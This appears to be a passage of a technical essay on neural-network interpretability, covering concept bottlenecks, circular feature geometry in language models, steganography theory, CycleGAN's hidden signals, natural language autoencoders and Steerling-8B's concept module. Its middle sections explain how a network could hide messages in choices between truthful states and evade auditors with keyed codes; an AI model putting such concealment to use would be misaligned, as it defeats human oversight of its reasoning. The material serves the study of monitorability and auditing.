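Anyone who knew the true value of every concept could write down the entire state without seeing the x-ray. The state therefore contains no information about the x-ray beyond those values, and a later stage cannot extract more by combining the coordinates.

This result did not apply to the x-ray code because its coin toss did not depend on the image. A deterministic network could replace the coin with a detail of the image, such as whether the number of bright pixels is odd. Each coordinate by itself would still reveal nothing about the machine if odd and even counts were equally likely for each machine. But neither coordinate would be exclusive any longer, since the first would carry one bit of information about the pixels. An auditor who looked only for the machine would miss this information, but could find it by checking whether the coordinate varied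 at all among patients with the same condition.

Randomness is also harmless if it is independent for each coordinate. If the input fixes the true concepts and the network adds independent noise to each exclusive coordinate, each value depends only on its own concept and its own noise, so combining the values reveals nothing extra. The code in the table works because both coordinates use the same coin toss. A designer can prevent such a code by making the labelled stage deterministic or by generating noise separately for each coordinate after the network has finished computing the values.

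For deterministic coordinates, the proof extends to small leaks:

H(Z | C) ≤ H(Z₁ | C₁) + H(Z₂ | C₂) + … + H(Zₖ | Cₖ).

If 112 coordinates share no randomness and each has at most 0.01 bits of surplus, together they have at most 1.12 bits. Small surpluses therefore can't add up to a large one, although 1.12 bits is still enough for a yes-or-no secret. If the coordinates share randomness, their joint surplus can exceed the sum of their separate surpluses. In the x-ray example, two coordinates that each have zero surplus have one bit of surplus together.

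So in a deterministic network, the third premise implies the fourth for stored information. This helps only designs that achieve exclusivity, which most concept bottlenecks with soft coordinates don't.

### Combinations of visible concepts

A network can base its behaviour on an unlabelled combination of coordinates even when no coordinate stores anything beyond what its label describes. Hinton and colleagues give an example with three-letter strings. "Wig" and "leg" are English words, but "weg" and "lig" are not. Suppose separate units record whether the first letter is *w* or *l* and whether the second is *i* or *e*. Every unit has a correct label, and the state contains only the letters, but whether the string is a word depends on the combination of letters rather than on any one of them.

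A weighted sum of these units can't detect the words. If it could, the totals for *w* with *i* and *l* with *e* would both exceed some threshold, while the totals for *w* with *e* and *l* with *i* stayed below it. But the two pairs of totals add to the same number, since each pair uses every letter once. The network needs an intermediate unit for a combination such as "*w* followed by *i*", or some other nonlinear step.

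This network contains no hidden information in the information-theoretic sense, because anyone who can read the letters can work out whether they form a word. But the reader has to know which combination to work out. Five yes-or-no concepts have 32 possible patterns, and there are about 4.3 billion ways to divide those patterns into two groups. A network could base a decision on any of these divisions, and the five labels don't show which one it uses. Hinton and colleagues warned that when a result depends on a whole pattern of interacting influences, the sense of understanding that comes from readable units "can often be illusory".

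To rule out such combinations, a designer would have to restrict how later stages use the coordinates, because no constraint on what the coordinates store can rule them out. That restriction belongs under the sixth premise.

### Circles in language models

In trained language models, some ordinary concepts appear to be held jointly by groups of coordinates. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the days of the week and the months of the year lie in order around circles inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

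A position on a circle takes two coordinates. Suppose January is at (1, 0) and the other months follow at intervals of 30 degrees, which puts March at (0.5, 0.866). The first number alone fits both March and November, and the second fits both March and May, so only the pair identifies March. A person could correctly label the axes "closeness to January" and "closeness to April", but neither label would show that the network was tracking the month.

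Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together, which distinguishes two ordinary features side by side from a feature that needs both coordinates. Latitude and longitude could be reducible, but a circle is not, because one coordinate always constrains the other. The researchers grouped similar entries from a sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters and scored each cluster for irreducibility. The clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers were unsure why they had not found more interpretable features of this kind.

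The researchers then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers moved the representation of the starting day to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the representation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole representation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

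A model may answer questions about months without moving around its circle of months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, but it appears to add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied part of the model's state from the sum "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

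The addition happens largely in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, and uses other circles, on which numbers repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps. A position on the ten-step circle can't distinguish 4 from 14, so the sum is spread over several features. Some of these sums never reach the output. When the model answered a question wrongly, copying its state into an addition problem still produced the correct total in 63% of cases. For twenty months after October, that total is 30. The total is a harmless hidden variable, but a reader who expected the model to rotate around the circle of months would look for it in the wrong place.

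The result is compatible with the experiments by Engels and colleagues, because moving a day around its circle changes which day later stages receive, whether those stages add by rotation or by converting the day to a number.

### Curves and their labels

Some features follow more complicated curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line contains. The average representations of counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. The count was therefore not stored along a single direction, even though a linear probe predicted it well (R² = 0.985). When the researchers replaced the part of the representation in those six dimensions with the average for another count, the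 model's prediction about whether to break the line changed.

Ten features from a dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder cover the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one feature is active at around 35 to 55 characters and another at around 45 to 65. This is coarse coding again, since the position on the curve depends on which neighbouring features are active and how strongly. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between a separate perpendicular direction for each count, which would take up too many dimensions, and a single direction, which would not keep the counts distinct enough.

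Labels for individual features can miss such a curve. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". It lists 23 sparse autoencoder features that reconstruct the curve. Their automatic labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" in titles, and descriptions of triangles, but none mentions rhyme. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also reports that automatic labels often miss what features do when models count characters. Some of these labels may be wrong, so the examples don't show how much of the problem comes from reading features separately. But even a correct label for a short stretch of a curve would not reveal what the whole curve represents.

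Researchers still disagree about what the shapes mean. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's representations of the seven days of the week (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). When they moved the model's state along the curve, its answers passed through neighbouring days in order. When they moved it in a straight line, the answers jumped between days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Changing one coordinate at a time, a standard way to test a coordinate's label, is also a straight-line movement, so it can push a model into states it would not normally enter.

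Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the orderly, gradual change depended on intervening near the model's output. In an early layer, the same movement had little effect close to each day and a large effect in between. They concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Engels and colleagues had suggested that points between the days might represent the time of day, because "very early" and "very late" shifted a day towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A movement of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

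They also found that a day's distance from the centre of the circle varies with certainty. When a sentence pointed equally to two days, the average distance was 21% to 27% smaller than when it pointed to one. The circle's two coordinates therefore hold both a day and a degree of confidence, and the joint label "day of the week" would leave out the confidence.

Different parts of one shape can also serve different purposes. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a small model to report the largest number it had seen so far in a sequence. The representations of the numbers formed a curve whose longest direction accounted for 70% of the variation. The model used this direction mainly to compare numbers and the rest of the representation to identify them. When the researchers kept the long direction fixed and replaced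 the rest with values from another number, the model reported that other number in 92% of the relevant cases. Replacing only the long direction had this effect in under 1%. A probe could read the numbers accurately (R² = 0.981) along a direction that had little in common with the one used for comparison. The model was deliberately minimal, and Hindupur and colleagues make no claim about how common this arrangement is in large models.

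Another approach is to choose the shape in advance. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) describes imposing a target geometry during training, such as one researchers have found in existing models, to test whether a model then learns the matching computation faster. A designer could use the same method to give a group of coordinates a single label, such as "month". An auditor would still have to check that the distance from the centre carries no other information, and that the model doesn't do the calculation elsewhere, as Llama does when it adds months as numbers.

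## Messages hidden in the choice between truthful states

The fifth premise requires the situation to determine every value, because a choice between truthful states can carry a message. A 16-degree afternoon is both "mild" and "cool", so a system could truthfully display either word and use the choice to answer yes or no to an unrelated question.

Exclusive, deterministic coordinates can't hold a joint code about the input, but that result covers only labels that describe facts about the input. Other labels describe the system itself, such as its current goal or the concept it is attending to. The label "attending to bone spurs" is true whenever the system attends to bone spurs, and it fully describes the coordinate's value. But the system determines when the label applies.

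### Three bits at each step

Suppose a system examines a knee x-ray in steps, attending to one concept at each step and displaying its value. Eight concepts, numbered from 0 to 7, are relevant, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the system measures all of them correctly. If the system attends to concept 5 and then to concept 2, an auditor sees two correct and relevant measurements. A later stage that uses this numbering also receives the bits 101 010, which are 5 and 2 in binary.

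A choice among eight equally likely concepts can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so twenty steps can carry 60 bits. Eleven steps would be enough to single out any person alive. The system could also store an intermediate result in the order in which it looks at the concepts, then read it back later. An auditor who checked all twenty values against the x-ray would find no errors.

Requiring the system to attend to each concept exactly once would reduce this capacity but not remove it. Eight concepts can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so their order can carry about 15.3 bits. Usually attending to the most relevant concept doesn't remove the capacity either. If the system does so 90% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other seven, each step still has about 0.75 bits of entropy, or about 15 bits over twenty steps.

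The capacity disappears if the situation alone fixes the state. Let M be the hidden message, S the situation and Z the sequence of displayed states. Then

I(M; Z | S) = H(Z | S) − H(Z | S, M) ≤ H(Z | S).

The size of the message is limited by how much choice the situation leaves the system. If the system always goes through the eight concepts in alphabetical order, H(Z | S) is zero and the order can't carry a message.

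The "situation" must mean the facts that a reader can check, and the reader must know the rule that turns those facts into a state. If the situation included every pixel of the x-ray, every deterministic network would satisfy the premise, because the same image always produces the same sequence. But the network could still let traces of the scanner determine which concept it attends to, and the sequence would then reveal the scanner. The rule "attend to the most relevant concept" is not enough if the network computes the relevance scores, because it could adjust them to produce an order that encodes a message.

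### The prisoners' problem

The scientific study of such messages began in 1983, when Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described two prisoners who want to plan an escape but can communicate only through messages that a warden reads. The warden passes on innocent messages and punishes the prisoners for anything that looks like a code. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), use the story to distinguish cryptography, which hides the content of a secret message, from steganography, which hides the message's existence.

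A letter about the weather would not alert the warden the way a string of random characters would. Steganography therefore normally hides messages in meaningful symbols, so showing that every symbol has a meaning does nothing to rule it out.

Simmons had encountered the problem in proposals for verifying a nuclear test ban. A third party, called the host, would decrypt each message that passed through a channel and confirm that it contained only the agreed information. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes how to get one hidden bit past this check. Each message has two encrypted versions, and both decrypt to the same correct text. The host decrypts whichever version arrives and concludes that nothing was hidden, "which, technically speaking, is true". The receiver also notes which version arrived, which gives the hidden bit.

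Digital signatures can hide much more information. In the two signature schemes that Simmons examined, the signer picks a random number for each signature, so one message has an enormous number of valid signatures. A signer can use a secret message in place of the random number. The signature is still valid, and a receiver who knows the signer's private key can recover the secret message. The hidden message can be as long as the visible one.

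### When a hidden message is undetectable

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. The warden sees a message and has to decide whether it came from the distribution of innocent messages, P_C, or from the distribution of messages with hidden content, P_S. Cachin measures the difference between them by their relative entropy:

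D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)].

The relative entropy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In that case, reading the message gives the warden no advantage over guessing, and Cachin calls the system perfectly secure. A small value still limits how well the warden can detect hidden messages. At 0.1 bits, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will miss at least 93% of them.

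Suppose an honest version of the x-ray system would attend to each of the eight concepts equally often. A careless code might use four of them with probability 3/16 each and the other four with probability 1/16 each. The relative entropy is then about 0.21 bits per step. One step reveals little, but if the steps are independent, each further step eventually multiplies the best possible auditor's chance of missing the code by about 0.87.

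A less detectable code would first combine the message with a random key of the same length. Every three-bit block would then be equally likely, so each concept would appear exactly as often as in the honest version. The relative entropy would be zero, so an auditor without the key could not detect the code, however many steps they examined.

Cachin warns that such results depend on how well the model of innocent messages fits reality. Random bits can perfectly hide an encrypted message, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Modeling innocent choices is even harder for an auditor of a neural network, because there is usually no honest copy of the network to learn from.

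Knowing more about the situation helps the auditor. Cachin also gives a version of the definition that accounts for outside events known to everyone, such as the news or the weather. For example, "bring an umbrella" might appear equally often in coded and innocent letters overall but stand out on sunny days. If the situation completely fixes the innocent state, any departure from it is visible, so the prisoners cannot send a message undetected.

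### Codes that no efficient test can find

Cachin's definition puts no limit on the warden's computing power. Hopper and colleagues consider a warden who can run only efficient tests, and they prove that prisoners can hide messages in almost any kind of communication.

In their basic construction, the prisoners share a secret key. The key selects a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible message, in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. To send a 1, the sender draws innocent messages until one has the value 1, then sends that one. This takes two draws on average. The receiver uses the key to compute the value. To the warden, the messages look like ordinary ones in their ordinary proportions.

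The function would divide the x-ray system's eight concepts into two groups in a new way at each step. The system would send one bit per step instead of three. On about one step in 256, all eight concepts would fall into the wrong group, so the code would need some redundancy to correct errors. But the sender would only need to be able to make innocent choices, without knowing their probabilities.

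An efficient test that detected these messages could also tell the keyed function from a truly random one. Cryptographers can build keyed functions that resist all such tests if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Hopper and colleagues show that secure steganography of this kind is possible only if one-way functions exist. Much of modern cryptography also assumes that they do.

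The theorem also assumes that the sender can draw innocent messages perfectly and independently, and can go back and draw again. Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their constructions, since a person who has to invent innocent messages may not be able to draw them this way.

The theorem also requires that no block of communication has a probability of one half or more. A block can consist of several messages, so a fairly predictable system can still send hidden messages slowly. Suppose the x-ray system attends to the most relevant concept 90% of the time and each step is independent. A single step is too predictable, but the most likely sequence of seven steps has a probability of only 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If the situation fixes every state, the most likely sequence has a probability of one however many steps the block contains, so the requirement is never met.

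A warden who can replace messages as well as read them can defeat the scheme. Hopper and colleagues note that replacing every message with a fresh draw from the innocent distribution destroys any hidden information. A designer could do something similar by letting an independent random device pick which relevant concept the x-ray system attends to. The situation still would not determine the state, but the system would not control the choice.

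Neural networks only partly fit the assumption of a secret key. Two stages of a network can share a key because training sets the weights of both. But an auditor who has the weights also has the key in some form, and can run the later stage to see how it responds to different sequences. The theorem therefore shows that examining the displayed states alone may never reveal the code, but not that the code would be undetectable to someone with full access to the network. Even with that access, finding a key among billions of weights could be difficult.

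### Whether training would find a code

The fact that such codes are possible doesn't show that a trained network will find one. The prisoners in the theorem agree on a key and a procedure in advance, but a network would have to develop a sender and a receiver together, through many small adjustments that each improve its score. If a code looks random to every efficient test, training provides little indication of which adjustments would help. Something in training would also have to favour a hidden message.

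This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce a cryptographic code, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would produce a crude one. Training had already produced a crude code in CycleGAN, an image translator, by 2017.

CycleGAN learns to turn one kind of image into another without matched pairs. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Training rewarded them for producing images that looked real to other networks, which were learning to spot fakes. It also rewarded them for recovering an image after converting it to the other kind and back, so for a photograph x, G(F(x)) had to match x.

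The reconstructed photographs were suspiciously accurate. One original photograph showed a white roof with black dots. The roof was solid grey in the map, but the reconstruction had the dots in the right places. Increasing the map's local contrast revealed a fine pattern in areas that had looked empty. Doing the same to a real map revealed no such pattern.

When the researchers added random noise to the maps, even noise too faint to notice, with a standard deviation of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, changed the reconstruction nearly as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some image detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had little effect. Most of the information was therefore in faint, fine-grained variation, not in the features a person would read from the map.

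G could also decode the pattern systematically. The researchers added a tree to a grass field in two places and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. Adding the same change to an unrelated map did not always produce a tree.

The networks hid this information because their training objective rewarded recovering the original photograph from the map and penalised maps that looked fake. A map's visible content is not enough to recover the right photograph, since one map can correspond to a vast number of photographs, which may differ in the colour of the roofs or the position of the trees. But many grids of pixels look like the same map to a person, and F stored the missing detail as a faint signal by choosing between them. A network can hide information in a similar way in digits of a coordinate that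 nobody reads.

G became better at reading such signals during training. Chu and colleagues could make it produce a chosen photograph by slightly altering almost any map, and the change needed became smaller over time. As a possible remedy, they suggested adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels, so that F could store the extra information there instead of in the visible image.

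The researchers could see this code with a contrast filter and remove it by compressing the image, so it was far from cryptographic. But it shows that training can produce a hidden code, without any intention to deceive, when the objective requires more information than the readable content provides. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) reports that language models can also hide information in text when people instruct them to.

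### Passing a network's state through text

Natural language autoencoders create a similar incentive, with text in place of maps. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built them for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A language model called the verbalizer receives a list of numbers from inside the target model and writes a description of it. A second model, the reconstructor, predicts the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the reconstruction error does not depend on whether the text is readable or true. The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

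A text description with 100 places where two wordings are equally natural could carry 100 bits through its wording alone. To look for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, keeping the meaning the same, then gave the results to the reconstructor. Accuracy fell only slightly, and the gap between the original and altered descriptions did not widen during training. If the wording had carried much of the information, accuracy should have collapsed, as it did when Chu and colleagues compressed CycleGAN's maps.

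Removing contradictory claims from the description did reduce accuracy substantially, as did shortening the description to two or three sentences. Both changes also remove content, so the researchers did not count these results as clear signs of a code. They concluded that there was "little evidence of steganography".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not seen steganography emerge, and they attribute much of this to the way training began. Both models first learned from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, so the verbalizer was already producing coherent text when training switched to rewarding reconstruction. In some early runs without this preparation, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. They think enough optimisation would probably lead to steganography eventually.

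Their test looks for information in the wording. It could miss a code in the choice of claims, because a good paraphrase or translation makes the same claims as the original. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that a good reconstruction depends little on true claims. It describes an autoencoder trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, starting from deliberately false summaries. Although 99.3% of its claims were implausible as descriptions of the text, this autoencoder recovered 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for one that began normally. Most of the normal autoencoder's claims were implausible too, and the plausible share fell from 21% to 7.6% as training improved the reconstruction.

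The researchers offer two explanations. One is that the descriptions usually quote the last word of the text correctly, which may supply most of the useful information. In support of this, an autoencoder that began with only the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns the last word, recovered 67% of the variation. The other is that the false claims follow a pattern. If texts about cooking regularly led to false claims about sailing, for example, the reconstructor could learn that sailing means cooking. This code would be in the claims themselves, so it would survive translation into French. The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

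*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule out this kind of code. If the verbalizer swaps the words "hot" and "cold" in every description and the reconstructor swaps them back, every reconstruction score stays the same, but a human reader gets the wrong account.

To test for such private conventions, Denamganaï gave the verbalizer's descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained with it. For Qwen2.5-7B, this reconstructor did as well with the descriptions as the one trained with the verbalizer. For another open model, Gemma-3-12B, the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer did better on some tests, which suggests that the two had developed a private convention.

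The descriptions' main weakness was that they left out or lost details a monitor would need, and private conventions did not explain this. In one test, a language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from among closely matched false ones. On a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, it scored 12% with the descriptions for Qwen, about 25% with those for Gemma, and 92% to 100% with the conversation itself. In another test, a linear probe could detect from the model's internal numbers whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

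A separate model writes these descriptions afterwards, and they don't affect what the target model does, so a code in them would not be concealed reasoning by the target. The danger would be more direct in a network that had to pass its own state through readable text before continuing its computation. Training such a network to preserve information through the text would reward the same kinds of code.

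One remedy is to reward true descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could show to be false. This substantially improved the accuracy of the checkable claims. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged.

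A passage usually has many true descriptions, and a reward for truth leaves even a perfectly truthful verbalizer free to choose among them. Bazzani and Mossing found that this choice can change during training. As the reconstruction kept improving, the descriptions became less informative about a book's historical period and the methods a model used to solve mathematics problems. They suggest that details more useful for reconstruction may have displaced this information.

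## Computation outside the labelled coordinates

The sixth premise requires everything that determines behaviour to pass through the labelled coordinates and to be visible there. The premise fails if information bypasses the coordinates, or if it passes through them correctly labelled but affects a decision through a rule that no label describes. Steerling-8B is a good test of both possibilities because Guide Labs trained this language model, which has about 8 billion adjustable values, around labelled concepts from the start and published measurements of how much of its output the concepts account for.

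### How Steerling-8B chooses a word

Most language models write from left to right, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, trained to fill in blanked-out tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts blank, and on each pass the model fills the position whose most likely token has the highest probability.

On every pass, an ordinary transformer with 32 layers produces a hidden state h for each position, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. Most language models would turn h directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a concept module that sits between the transformer and this output layer. It works as follows:

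1. A small network reads h and gives each of 33,732 known concepts an activation between 0 and 1. Training pushes these activations to match labels that an automated annotator attached to the training text.
2. A second small network does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels during training.
3. Every concept has its own direction, a list of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results, which gives k̂ for the known concepts and û for the unknown ones.
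4. The module subtracts both sums from h. Whatever remains is the residual, ε.

The output layer receives the total, h̄ = k̂ + û + ε. Because this layer only takes weighted sums, the score for a token y splits into three parts:

ℓ(y) = k̂·W(y) + û·W(y) + ε·W(y),

where W(y) is the list of weights for that token. The first two parts split further into one contribution per concept. After the main training run, Guide Labs limited the module to the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones, so at most 160 concepts contribute to a score. At most 32 of them have a label that anyone chose in advance. In Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, researchers interpret the unknown concepts after training by checking which tokens their directions favour.

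The sum is exact whatever the concepts mean. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and the token's weights are (1, 2), so its score is 5. If k̂ is (2, 0) and û is (0.5, 0.5), the residual is (0.5, 0.5), and the three parts of the score are 2, 1.5 and 1.5. If we replace k̂ with an arbitrary list, (−4, 7), the residual becomes (6.5, −6.5), and the parts become 10, 1.5 and −6.5, which still add up to 5.

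Madsen and colleagues note that h̄ is identical to h when the residual is included. If nobody edits a concept, the output layer therefore receives exactly what the transformer produced, and the scores are the same as without the module. The module influences the model through training, which randomly drops part of the residual and, for much of the run, replaces the model's own concept activations with the annotator's labels. Both measures push the transformer to express its predictions through concepts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes the same order, in which the ordinary transformer steps come before the concepts.

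*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier description of the design, reports removing the direct path from the hidden state to the output, so that only k̂ + û reached the output layer. That would be a real bottleneck, although three-quarters of its concepts would still have no labels in advance. The finished model has a residual channel, which an auditor who relied on the earlier description would overlook.

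### What the concepts account for

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of the output comes from concepts by taking the absolute sizes of the three parts of a score and calculating the combined share of the known and unknown concepts. This share averaged 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a second stage of training and 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions.

These figures include the unknown concepts, so they don't show how much of the output comes from the labelled ones. The unknown concepts are also trained to reproduce everything in h that the correct known concepts leave out. They therefore function much like a residual, but one split into pieces that researchers can try to name.

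A large share also doesn't mean that concepts decide which token wins. Suppose the model is choosing between "approve" and "refuse":

| Token | From concepts | From the residual | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 8.8 | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| refuse | 8.9 | 0.9 | 9.8 |

Concepts supply about 90% of both scores and slightly favour "refuse", but the residual gives "approve" the higher score. The share also measures size rather than information, and a small number can hold as many bits as a large one. At 16 bits per number, the residual can hold up to 65,536 bits at each position. That is only its maximum capacity, and there is no evidence that Steerling-8B uses the residual to hide anything.

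Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the trained model changed its results on several benchmarks only slightly. Madsen and colleagues instead trained a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, without the residual. From the start of training, it predicted text worse than the version with the residual, and it never caught up. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, it levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with the residual and 25% for guessing.

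The two results are compatible. A model may need the residual to learn well but depend on it less by the end of training, especially if training regularly drops part of it. The first result is an average over benchmark questions, so it doesn't rule out a rare kind of input on which the residual determines the answer. Both tests left the unknown concepts in place. Without a residual, the measured share rises to 100% by definition, and Madsen and colleagues don't treat that as evidence of a better decomposition. They kept the residual because removing it reduced capability too much.

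### Performance and scale

Steerling-8B performs about as well as older open models of its size and worse than several newer ones. Madsen and colleagues compared it with six others on seven benchmarks:

| Model | Training computation relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
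| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

The six other models average 57.8. LLaDA, like Steerling-8B, is a diffusion model, and the gap between them grew after both were trained to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, LLaDA then scored 54.7 and Steerling-8B scored 33.6. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concepts on performance, because the models also differ in training data and in how much computation they used. Madsen and colleagues traced some of Steerling-8B's early weaknesses to other choices, including too little mathematics and code in the training data.

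Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training models that differed only in whether they had a concept module. The transformers in these models had between 10 million and 5 billion adjustable values. They concluded that the module increases prediction error by a small amount that does not grow with scale. The smallest models complicate this estimate because the module accounts for about 89% of their adjustable values, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. The trend still predicted Steerling-8B's performance fairly well. Its prediction error was 2.72, against a forecast of 2.61, although it used about 250 times as much computation as the largest training run behind the forecast.

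Measures of interpretability also improved with scale, as larger models detected the annotated concepts more accurately and the known and unknown parts of their representations overlapped less. But the evidence doesn't show that the residual will disappear in a large enough model. A formula based only on total computation predicts that the concept share will approach 100% as computation grows, but its forecast for Steerling-8B was 91.5%, above the measured 87.6%. A second formula, which treats model size and training data separately, fitted the smaller models much better. Its forecast for Steerling-8B was 84.4%, and it predicts that the share will level off at about 86%.

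Instruction training also reversed one improvement. The measure of overlap between known and unknown concepts fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second stage of training, then rose to 2.86 after instruction training, although the share from concepts increased. Like correlation, the overlap measure detects only linear relationships.

### What people tested about the concept library

Guide Labs built its library of known concepts by having a language model tag millions of passages, grouping similar tags, and having the model name each group. A fluent name might not describe anything people recognise, so Madsen and colleagues ran a study with human annotators.

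Nine annotators judged 100 concepts using only lists of words. Each list contained the words that were unusually common in passages with one of the concepts. For example, if "goalkeeper" appeared in 2% of passages about football and 0.1% of all passages, it would be 20 times as common as usual and rank high on the football list. The annotators suggested names and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27%, and an incoherent or noisy list in 17%.

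Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the library's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them. The language model was good at naming these groups of words, though Madsen and colleagues caution that the study doesn't validate every concept in the library.

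The study tested the library, not the trained network. A concept can have a sensible name while its coordinate responds to something else. To test the network itself, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well the tokens that each concept's direction makes more likely match the concept's name. After the second stage of training, the average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match and 4 means a good match with some noise. Guide Labs also reports that Steerling-8B detects known concepts in passages with an AUC of 96.2%. Neither test checks whether an activation carries information beyond its label.

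### The five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training makes a particular kind of explanation meet five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts how much an edit will change the output, within a stated tolerance.
3. Validity: training has prepared the model for that kind of edit.
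4. Interpretation: the human description of each variable accurately states what the variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

Agreement is easy to check at the concept module. If each unit of a concept's activation adds 2 points to a token's score, lowering the activation from 0.8 to 0.3 lowers the score by exactly 1 point, provided the residual stays fixed during the edit. If the module recalculated the residual, it would cancel the edit by adding the point back.

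These conditions are weaker than the six premises. Coverage can be less than 100%, whereas the sixth premise allows no remainder. The first three conditions can also hold when a label is incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender, which they count as a failure of the fourth condition. The explanation would correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but the reader would not know that gender was involved.

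No condition requires people to understand how the transformer computes the concept activations. Madsen and colleagues "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable" and limit the guarantee to particular questions about an output. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary for general readers, likewise describes Steerling-8B as "not a fully transparent model".

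The module receives the hidden state only after the transformer has computed it, so it does not show how the transformer did so. Suppose someone asks a model of this kind which month comes six months after August. The module might show that a concept for calendar months contributed most to the answer "February", but it would not show whether the transformer had recalled the answer, moved around a circle of months, or added the months as numbers, as Llama-3.1-8B appears to do.

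### Outside criticism

In *simulus shortform*, the forum user simulus objects to training a model's activations to match human labels, because the model could come to look interpretable without the labelled concepts affecting its decisions. simulus compares this training to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the same signals that people use to check it.

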